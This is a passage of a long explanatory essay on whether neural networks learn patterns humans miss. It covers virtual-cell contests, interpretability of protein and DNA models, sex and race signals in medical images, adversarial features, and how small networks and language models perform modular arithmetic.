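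Another reply is that the scoring can mislead. Switching off one gene leaves most of the others nearly unchanged, so a method that always predicts the average can score well while giving no information about the particular gene. H. E. Miller and colleagues argued in *Deep learning perturbation models can outperform baselines on calibrated metrics* (2026) that AI models can outperform such simple methods when the score reliably separates informative predictions from uninformative ones. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers such results and concludes that "the jury is still out".

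### Two contests and a better model

In the Arc Institute's first Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest held in 2025, teams had to predict the effects of switching off genes in human embryonic stem cells, after receiving some examples from the same cells. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the models had a higher average error than the baseline, and that the winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. One team showed that simply exaggerating a model's predictions could improve its score on another measure. The company Turbine came 15th with a regression method from 1970, according to its article *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

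The second contest was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams saw six new types of cell only in their normal state and had to predict the effects of switching off particular genes. This is closer to what doctors need, because many diseased cells don't survive well enough in a laboratory for experiments.

According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the leading teams all started with the measured effects of switching off the same genes in other cells and adjusted them. Nearly all of the 300 test genes already appeared in public data. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, helped by its own data on more than 200 types of cell. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33 after cleaning up 222 public datasets, without using a foundation model. Xaira Therapeutics came third. It used a foundation model trained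 on more than 37 million cells, but corrected the model's predictions with earlier experiments.

The ten leading models in the validation round captured what cells have in common but missed much of what makes each type different. When researchers switch off the same gene in different types of cell, the measured similarity between the responses is about 0.55, but the models predicted 0.77 to 0.89. They also predicted far too many effects. Switching off a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 others significantly, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that the models don't yet add much to a direct measurement in another type of cell.

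A few days later, on 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind released CellGemma. Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* describes training the model on more than 564 million cell states. CellGemma was the only model in the comparison to outperform the average response in all 32 tests. Xataka's *Durante años ningún modelo de IA ha sido capaz de entender* gives its overall score as 48.9%, against 32.7% for the average response and 30.8% for the best earlier model. To achieve this, Google DeepMind gave CellGemma the average response and trained it to predict only how a particular cell would depart from it.

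The team then looked for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can recognise and attack. CellGemma simulated the effects of 15,000 drugs and of silencing nearly 20,000 genes. Xataka reports that the researchers kept drugs whose predicted effect matched that of silencing the drug's known target. In the laboratory, several of the drugs raised GPNMB, and immune cells that could not clear the tumour cells on their own eliminated them after treatment with the drugs. The matching step also provides a possible explanation for each drug's effect, which is that the drug blocks its known target. The death of the tumour cells shows that the prediction was useful, but testing the explanation would take a separate experiment.

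Even so, AI represents cells far less well than proteins. The main reason is poor measurement, and the number of values a network can hold matters little. Bunne and Regev (2026), in *Beyond Representation*, note that a common method of measuring single cells captures only 5% to 20% of each cell's RNA copies. Cellular Intelligence, an AI company, announced a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels in which poor measurements limited models of cells, while protein models performed well despite the usual sequencing errors. Premise 4 may be right that AI can represent far more parts than people can, but only if someone has measured them.

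### Looking inside the models

Where the models predict well, researchers can try to find out what they have learned. The simplest approach is to compare a model's internal numbers with known biology. Many protein models use attention, which sets how strongly each position in the chain influences the processing of another. *From conservation scores to language models* reports that in some parts of these networks, up to 63% of the strongest links joined amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, against 1.3% by chance. The models had received only sequences, but biologists already knew the shapes, so this is a rediscovery. According to the review, a correlation also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. The correlation meets only the first of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's three conditions for a representation.

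A model's individual activations are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few of them for any one input. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate each feature and try to work out what those inputs have in common.

*InterPLM* (2024) applied the method to a small version of the protein model ESM-2, which represents each amino acid with 320 numbers. The autoencoder was trained on 5 million proteins and had 10,240 features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes the result as thousands of interpretable features, for things such as binding sites and recurring structural patterns. Most of this was again known biology, because the researchers identified features by matching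 them with labels in protein databases.

A few mismatches were more useful. One feature in *InterPLM* marked a short pattern called the Nudix box and was also active on a protein whose database entry didn't mention one. Other evidence confirmed that the protein had the pattern. This corrected an entry without adding a new concept, but many such corrections could be valuable. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a standard database of short functional patterns held only about 350 in 2025, because finding one by experiment is slow.

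The matching can find only concepts that people already have, so it is a weak test for alien ones. The study of ESMC, a larger protein model, used GPT-5 to describe all 16,384 features of its autoencoder, including 2,984 for binding sites and 1,189 for catalysis. These descriptions don't show that the model contains no alien concepts, because a language model can write a description of anything. A description shows understanding only if someone can use it to predict where the feature will be active.

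Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to Evo 2, as *PairSAE* (2026) notes. The Arc Institute and Goodfire, an interpretability company, found features for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out, for elements of protein structure, and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Biologists already knew of all of these and could check them against existing genome maps. The boundary features also worked on woolly mammoth DNA, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of known genes.

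In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), Goodfire's researchers looked for a representation of evolutionary relatedness inside the model. For each of many bacterial species, they averaged the model's activations over DNA from that species to get a single point. The points lay close to a curved surface, and the distance between two species along it tracked how far apart they are on the evolutionary tree. Distance along the surface differs from straight-line distance, just as a flight from London to Sydney is longer than a straight tunnel between them would be. Researchers can estimate it by adding up short steps between neighbouring points.

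Biologists already had a version of this tree, which provided the check. Related species also have similar DNA, so almost any good summary of their sequences would place them near one another. The result adds to knowledge about Evo 2 by showing that people can discover how a network arranges information in a space they can't visualise.

There are fewer cases where biologists learned something about biology from a model. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined a model that predicts how much heat a nanobody, a small antibody fragment, can withstand. Some of the features the model linked to stability corresponded to known causes, such as the sulphur bonds that hold the chain together, while others corresponded to amino acids that nobody had connected with stability. Finding the known causes gives some reason to take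 the new ones seriously, but the new ones remain candidates until someone replaces those amino acids and measures the melting temperature.

The best case so far concerns Alzheimer's disease. In January 2026 Goodfire and Prima Mente, a startup, reported on a model that Prima Mente had trained on fragments of DNA from blood and that could help distinguish people with Alzheimer's from people without it. The researchers found that the model's predictions relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which nobody had reported as a sign of Alzheimer's. They built a much simpler classifier that used fragment length, and it also worked on a separate group of people.

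In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, this sign of Alzheimer's was machine-only and then became human. Anyone can understand the length of a fragment, and cancer researchers were already using fragment lengths in blood tests, so the sign was never alien. People had missed it because the pattern is spread over a huge number of fragments and they had not thought to look there. Simplifying the classifier showed that the biomarker still worked without the original network, but it didn't show why Alzheimer's changes the fragments.

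### Prediction without explanation

Ball doubts that models like these amount to understanding. In his Chemistry World column, he compares Evo to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese perfectly by looking up the replies in a handbook, without understanding any of them. Ball accepts that Evo is impressive and useful, but he objects to the idea that biologists should leave difficult biology to it, because Evo reveals almost nothing about what molecules do.

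He supports this with two laboratory discoveries. Angelika Feldmann and colleagues found that at least some distant stretches of DNA activate a gene through repeated brief contacts, rather than acting like a switch. Alexander Stark and colleagues found hundreds of stretches of fruit fly DNA that silence genes, in tightly packed regions that biologists had assumed were irrelevant. People can understand both findings, which is evidence against giving up on human understanding, but this doesn't show that AI could never have helped to find them.

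The Chinese Room comparison also leaves out what can be learned from the handbook. The person in the room learns nothing from it, but a linguist who studied it might find that its entries follow rules of grammar. Interpretability researchers are in the linguist's position, and the work on fragment lengths shows that they can sometimes learn something new. But somebody has to extract such knowledge from the model and test it.

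Bunne and Regev, two leading advocates of virtual cells, accept some of this criticism. They write that "prediction alone is insufficient" and that without a clear mechanism it is hard to tell a real insight from a spurious correlation. They claim that early models often match or exceed simpler methods, which is hard to reconcile with the comparisons from 2025, but they say that models can't yet match laboratory experiments in the most demanding settings.

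Bunne and Regev propose building models that researchers can ask why something happens. An immunologist might ask whether an immune response comes from signals nearby or from distant tissues, and the model would compare the possible causes. Its explanations would help only if they were correct, and plausible explanations are easier to produce than correct ones. Bunne and Regev therefore expect small, careful experiments to remain necessary.

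The team that came second in the 2026 challenge took a more modest approach, using separate modules to predict whether a gene's activity would rise or fall, by how much, and how the change would vary from cell to cell. Sina Khodaveisi, one of the team's two members, told DeepTech深科技 that separating the tasks makes it easier to see how the model reaches a result. A biologist can then find out which module made a mistake, but the modules need not correspond to anything in the cell.

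## Patterns in medical images that specialists do not see

A neural network sometimes detects information in a medical image that a doctor looking at the same image does not. Missing measurements can't explain this difference, although they do limit AI models of cells.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The photographs show blood vessels branching out from a pale circle called the optic disc, and a darker area around the fovea, where vision is sharpest. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on about 1.8 million of these photographs from 284,335 patients. They were mainly interested in heart disease, but the networks also predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97.

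The AUC, or "area under the curve", is how often the network gives a man's retina a higher "male" score than a woman's. Here it does so 97% of the time, an AUC of 0.97. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Poplin's team didn't test doctors on the same task, but Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues did in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of retinal images, each with one man's and one woman's, and asked which was the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance.

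To find out what the networks were using, Poplin's team made heatmaps of the areas that mattered most to each prediction. Ophthalmologists agreed that 78% of the maps for predicting sex highlighted the optic disc and 71% highlighted the blood vessels. A heatmap shows where a network finds information, but not what that information is. These maps also came from smaller, less accurate networks that the team had trained separately, so the main network might have relied on something else.

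*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) lists some of the guesses that followed, including traces of mascara. The team trained its own network, which identified sex correctly in 82.9% of single photographs, and used it to test an idea about chromosomes. Most women have two X chromosomes and switch one off at random in each cell, which might leave a patchwork in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X, so they should have no patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 people with the syndrome as female, so the team dropped the idea.

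Covering parts of each photograph with a grey square worked better. The network's classification usually changed most when the square hid the area around the optic disc. The researchers then examined hundreds of photographs that the network had classified with high confidence, and noticed that the angles between the main vessels differed between men and women. They taught this cue in an online quiz, but the 210 people who completed it averaged 54%, and the best scored around 70%. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network also used other features that "remain unknown or even unconceivable to us".

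### Teaching people the cues

An unknown pattern is very different from an inconceivable one, and Delavari's team made some progress in identifying unknown patterns in photographs of the retina. They trained a network, studied its heatmaps, and had it alter photographs to look more male or more female. The "male" versions had thick, vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc. The researchers used these results to form 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those also held up in another 400. Those five were that men's retinas had longer vessels, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

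The ophthalmologists then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and their score rose to 65.9%. A group of 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs reached 66.2%, so years of looking at retinas gave the doctors no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to telling the sex of day-old chicks, which professionals take years to master. In an earlier experiment, novices did as well as the professionals once somebody had told them which feature to look for.

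Because the participants chose between paired images, their scores are directly comparable to an AUC. The network that inspired the hypotheses had an AUC of only 0.73, so people learned most of what it could do. But that network was trained on just 3,306 photographs, and the participants' 66% is still far below the 97% of Poplin's network.

Some of the gap probably comes from cues that Delavari's team didn't examine. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a network that identified sex correctly in 85.4% of healthy eyes from an outside clinic but only 69.4% of eyes with a diseased fovea, which suggests the fovea matters too. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) reports good results from a small training set of eyes damaged by diabetes and raises the possibility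 that the disease looks different in men and women.

### How faint cues add up

Even the best of the verified cues is weak. Men's retinas had an average of 349 branching points and women's 333, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, was about 56. The difference $d$ is therefore only 0.3 standard deviations. If a person could combine $n$ independent cues of this strength, and each followed a bell curve, the share of pairs they got right would be

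$$\Phi\left(d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With $d=0.3$, this gives:

| Number of cues | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 80 | 97% |

About 80 faint differences would be enough to match the accuracy of Poplin's network. Real cues overlap, so it would take more of them, and nobody has shown that the network works this way. But the calculation shows that near-perfect accuracy isn't evidence that the network has a concept people lack. A doctor can't weigh 80 slight differences at a glance, but could measure them one at a time and add them up.

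Yamashita and colleagues similarly combined measurements of vessel angles, optic disc shape and colour in a formula that scored 77.9%. Dieck and colleagues call this figure an AUC, but Delavari and colleagues call it an accuracy, so it is hard to compare with the networks' results. It may also be too high, because Delavari and colleagues point out that the team tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for chance findings.

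### Race in X-rays

The differences between men's and women's retinas are real properties of eyes. A network can also pick up an artefact, a pattern that comes from how people collected the data. For example, if one hospital treats mostly men and its camera takes slightly darker pictures, a network could learn to label dark pictures as male, which would be useless at another hospital.

The possibility of artefacts matters most for the finding that networks can tell a patient's race from X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They used three sets of chest X-rays from nearly 209,000 patients, along with other kinds of scan. The AUC was around 0.98 on chest X-rays and stayed above 0.9 on those from hospitals outside the training data.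 It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years of chest imaging experience, to judge race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did barely better than guessing. The researchers deliberately gave them no training, so the test doesn't show whether they could learn to do it.

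Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social and political category, and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect a single anatomical sign. They tested several indirect ones:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | predict race from the diagnoses alone | at most 0.61 |
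| Breast density | predict race from density and age | 0.61 |
| Bone density | cap the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone | about 0.95 |
| Several factors together | predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | at most 0.65 |

A low AUC in the bone test would have suggested that bone was the source, while a high AUC in any of the other tests would have made the factor tested a plausible explanation.

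The researchers also tried to find where in the image the information was. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, describes cutting each X-ray into a three-by-three grid. Removing any one square made almost no difference, and a network that saw only one square from the top row still had an AUC of about 0.87. This rules out a telltale label in one corner. The researchers could not isolate the information with filters either. A low-pass filter blurs an image so that only broad shapes remain, and a high-pass filter removes the shapes and leaves fine texture. Networks did well with either until the blurring became severe. Some of the high-pass images were so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

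These tests rule out each factor as the whole explanation, but the team acknowledges that they do not rule out a combination of many weak ones. Disease may still play a part, because the AUC dropped to 0.75 when the researchers trained a network on data in which diseases were equally common in each group. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which may account for some of the drop.

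### How much is an artefact

Gichoya's team argued that the result was not an artefact because the networks worked across hospitals, and because two of the hospitals had imaged all patients in the same way, "presumably independently of race". The second argument turned out to be weak. William Lotter reported in 2024 that technical settings contribute to the result, and Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, say that the view from which staff take the X-ray is one of the major contributors.

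Suppose two groups of patients are equally large, and staff X-ray 60% of one group and 40% of the other lying in bed. Someone could then guess a patient's group correctly 60% of the time just from whether the patient was lying down. If hospitals across the country share this habit, testing the network at a different hospital won't expose it.

Sutariya and Petersen left out side views and used only one image per patient. They trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and tested how well a simple classifier could predict race from its activations, which gave an AUC of 0.64. Banerjee's team had got 0.80 to 0.86 in a similar test on the same collection of X-rays with the same type of network. The later test also differed in including Hispanic patients and balancing the test images for disease and race. Still, much of the original signal seems to depend on which images researchers choose.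 Cropping the images to the lungs reduced the AUC on another hospital's X-rays from 0.62 to 0.59, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the information about race lies in the brightness of the pixels rather than in the anatomy. They counted how many pixels had each shade of grey and ignored where the pixels were. According to Sutariya and Petersen, these counts are enough to identify race. Shuffling the pixels would leave the counts unchanged, so a network can make the prediction without using shapes. Anyone can plot such counts, but it is still unclear whether they differ because of patients' bodies or because of the machines' settings.

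Artefacts of X-ray technique can't explain every result of this kind. *Not Color Blind* (2021) reports that a network could predict race from black-and-white maps of the blood vessels in premature babies' retinas, which leave out the colour of the retina. But a pattern that remains after such checks may be another collection of faint cues, as in the adult retinas, rather than a new concept. The case for a new concept would be stronger if the pattern persisted across equipment and procedures, researchers couldn't break it down into things they already measure, and it helped to explain or predict something else. Neither the retinal work nor the X-ray work has met all three conditions.

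It is also unclear whether networks rely on the race information when they diagnose disease or, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, only carry it in their activations. Yang and colleagues found that a diagnostic network missed disease more often in some groups, including Black women, and suggest that the race information it encodes could be the cause. Sutariya and Petersen cite evidence that diagnostic networks hold little more information about race than a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that diagnostic training adds little such information.

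*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) points to a simpler cause of some of the disparities. A diagnostic network gives each X-ray a score, and hospitals treat scores above a threshold as positive. If healthy patients in one group tend to get slightly higher scores, a shared threshold gives that group more false alarms, even if the network ranks patients within each group equally well. Results from nine public chest X-ray networks fit this explanation. The AUC didn't differ significantly by race in any of them, but false-alarm rates did for at least 12 of the 13 findings tested. A network trained from random weights showed the same pattern, so the disparity doesn't depend on pretraining.

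### Learning from wrong labels

Researchers can't easily separate the invisible patterns in X-rays from everything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) separated such patterns in ordinary photographs. They used adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because an image contains so many numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. Suppose a network's "cat" score were a simple weighted sum of them, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score would add about 15 to it, while random changes of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.04. The experiment used such changes as follows:

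1. The researchers train a network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They take a photograph of, say, a dog and pick another label at random, such as "cat". They adjust the pixels slightly until the network classifies the photograph as a cat. To a person it still looks like the same dog.
3. They label the altered photograph "cat", and do the same with the rest of the collection.
4. They train a new network on the altered photographs and their new labels only.
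5. They test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

To a person, the new network's training data would look mislabelled. Yet the network classified ordinary photographs well, including those of cats. It couldn't have learned this from the visible animals, because the labels were random, regardless of which animal was visible. It must have learned from the tiny changes. If those changes had been meaningless quirks of the first network, learning them wouldn't have helped the second network recognise real cats. So photographs of real cats must contain patterns of the same kind, which people don't notice but which help to tell cats from other things.

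Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because a small change to the image can destroy or reverse them. They describe the patterns as "highly predictive, yet brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The "thus" is too strong, because brittleness explains only why people can't see the patterns, and people can understand things they can't see. Biologists, for example, understand the ultraviolet markings on petals. The experiment shows that people have trouble perceiving the patterns, but not whether they could understand them after a computer had amplified them.

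*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful these patterns are. It argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not real features in this sense. Concepts are reusable, so a pattern that helps with only one kind of training is closer to a shortcut than to a concept.

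*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes a different objection, that some adversarial examples use no feature of the data and instead exploit blind spots in one particular network. It calls these adversarial bugs. A researcher who finds that a network responds to something invisible therefore can't assume that the response reflects anything in the world. The relabelling experiment can test this, because a second network would not learn to recognise real cats from the first network's blind spots.

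## How neural networks add and count

Hidden patterns in the retina are hard to identify partly because nobody has a full list of the differences between men's and women's eyes. In arithmetic, people already know every right answer and why it is right, so they only have to find out how a network reaches it.

### Addition on a clock face

On a clock, 10 + 5 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers, dividing by 12 and keeping the remainder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

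The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen, so it had apparently memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it on the same pairs, and after around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nothing in the network's weights looked like addition. The team used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into regular waves, to find how the network added. As an input number went up from 0 to 112, the activations rose and fell in waves, and only five frequencies mattered.

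A wave of this kind can store a number as an angle. At frequency $k$, the number $n$ sits at an angle of $2\pi kn/113$ on a circle, and the network holds the cosine and sine of that angle, which are the point's horizontal and vertical positions. To add two numbers, it has to add their angles, and a formula from school trigonometry does this by multiplication:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

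A matching formula gives the sine. The network then scores every candidate answer $c$, roughly by

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

and outputs the candidate with the highest score. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when $c$ is the right answer.

Addition modulo 7 is a smaller case that can be worked by hand. 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With frequency 1, each candidate answer $c$ gets the score $\cos(2\pi(9-c)/7)$, and frequency 2 doubles the angle.

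| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours score fairly close to it. The second frequency places the same numbers in a different order round the circle, so different wrong answers score close to the right one, and its lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, any single frequency would leave some wrong answer scoring 0.998 against 1 for the right one, and a little noise could reverse the result, which is a good reason to use several frequencies.

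Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the calculation to test whether the waves were a by-product, like the brain-like rhythms in the simulated microprocessor. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's error much larger, and they report that performance fell to chance without these frequencies. Deleting everything else reduced the already tiny error by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the network's 512 neurons (the units in its middle layer) with values from a formula in sines and cosines, and the accuracy didn't change.

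This account also helps explain the sudden jump in accuracy. The team tested how well the network would have done at each stage of training using only the five frequencies. They found that the new method formed gradually between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, while accuracy on unfamiliar pairs stayed low. Training also penalised large weights, and accuracy on those pairs jumped when this penalty removed the memorised answers.

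Multiplication modulo a prime number took longer to explain in the same way. Networks learned it, but their activations contained waves of every frequency, and researchers concluded that the method was different and less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If those numbers are placed around a six-hour clock in that order, starting at position 0, then 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3. Adding these positions gives position 5, which holds the number 5. This is the correct answer, since 2 × 6 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The network multiplies by adding positions, as a slide rule does. With the numbers in this order, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into neat groups.

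### One circle, two methods

A clear plot of a network's activations can still lead people to infer the wrong method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer. The other had fixed attention, so it could not adjust how strongly each input number influenced the result. When the researchers plotted each network's activations for the 59 numbers along suitable pairs of directions, the points formed a circle. Readers of the earlier work would have assumed that both networks added angles.

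Only the standard transformer did. The other network averaged the two points, a method that is easy to try on a clock face. The midpoint between 3 and 5 lies towards 4, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 6. The midpoint between 9 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 10. All three pairs add up to 8 on a clock, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 4 and 10. Each possible sum has its own line, so a network can add by averaging two points and finding the nearest line. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza, which gives the method its name.

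The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network that uses the pizza method should therefore be less confident about numbers on opposite sides of the circle. With $w=2\pi k/59$, the predicted scores are

$$\text{clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c))\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

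The confidence of the network with fixed attention did depend on the difference between the two inputs. When the researchers isolated its circles one at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs. The clock formula explained 75%, which many people would consider good if they had no other formula to compare it with.

The network makes up for this weakness by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually closer together on another. It got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

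Zhong and colleagues found circular representations in only 34% of their one-layer transformers and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The team left these for future study, so the clock and the pizza explain a minority of the networks that learned this task.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are less different than they look, because both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Since 59 is prime, the networks can't divide the numbers into exact classes like these, but a group of neurons can respond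 to roughly every fourth number, and several such groups together single out one answer. Even if both methods approximate the theorem, the clock and the pizza may still differ, and a researcher who wants to know which sums a network is likely to get wrong still needs to know which method it uses.

### Rearranging five books

There are 120 ways to rearrange five books on a shelf, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. Addition modulo 113 also forms a group, but unlike addition, two rearrangements can give a different result when done in the opposite order.

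Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine two rearrangements. They concluded that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, a table of numbers that describes a movement such as a rotation, and then multiply the two matrices. The clock method is a special case in which the matrices rotate a circle. Scores calculated from two families of matrices explained 85% of the variation in the network's outputs, and removing the parts of the network that were noise according to the theory did not worsen its performance.

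Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same task and kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but found no sign of matrix multiplication apart from a trivial case with single numbers. They noticed that most neurons produced only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponded to a set of related rearrangements called a coset. For example, one neuron might help establish whether the first book ends up in fifth place. Its inputs from the two rearrangements cancel out if the book ends up there and not otherwise. There are 25 such combinations of book and place, and together they identify the final order.

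Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for the matrix theory fitted their own theory equally well, then tested theirs by altering the networks. Their theory implies that a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from non-zero, so reversing the sign of both inputs should make no difference, while reversing only one should make accuracy collapse. Accuracy was 100% with both reversed and 0% with one reversed. They also made the neurons turn negative totals positive instead of setting them to zero. The networks still got everything right, with even less error, which the matrix theory doesn't predict.

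Despite the strong evidence for cosets, a third team found that both explanations were incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) note that the matrix theory didn't explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The coset theory left many of the weights unexplained, and some weights consistent with it would give wrong answers. In their own account, the network learns a set of evenly spaced points, and each rearrangement swaps these points among themselves. With four books the points form a tetrahedron, which the team drew directly from a network's weights. The five points for five books are harder to draw because they lie on a sphere in four-dimensional space.

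They also used a stricter test. If people really understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. The team therefore turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. For 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five books, the coset explanation always gave a minimum of 0%. The new explanation gave a minimum close to 100% for about half of the networks, in a third of the time needed to check every pair, and 0% for the rest.

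A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the proof may have been too cautious. Wu and colleagues accept that the coset theory contains real insights. But when they repeated the earlier alterations on a network that the theory could not fit, they got similar results. Such experiments can rule out an explanation, but passing them is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

These networks have a single hidden layer and perform a task that mathematicians understand completely. Even so, three teams disagreed about them, and the third claims to understand only about half of the networks it examined. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since proved that two-layer networks learn wave-like representations for such tasks.

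### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn to add as a side effect of predicting text, so their methods could easily be messier. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three medium-sized models adding two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that they represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. From above, a spring looks like a circle. If one turn covers ten numbers, 3, 13 and 23 appear at the same point on that circle, but from the side they are at different heights.

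The models' helix combines a straight line, which gives its height, with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd from even, and the one that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. The line needs one dimension and each circle needs two, so the helix has nine dimensions, too many to draw in a single picture.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave a model a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced that number's activations with the point on the helix for the right number and measured how much the right answer's score rose. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, it rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the real activations. Using the nine directions in which the activations vary most gave only 6.1, so the helix captures something more specific than general variation.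 The helix did worse than those nine directions on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, which suggests that it leaves out some of the numbers' structure.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the clock method. They showed that certain layers take in the helices of the two numbers and produce the helix of the sum, but they couldn't isolate the trigonometry in between. They also say the clock may be only one of several methods the models use together.

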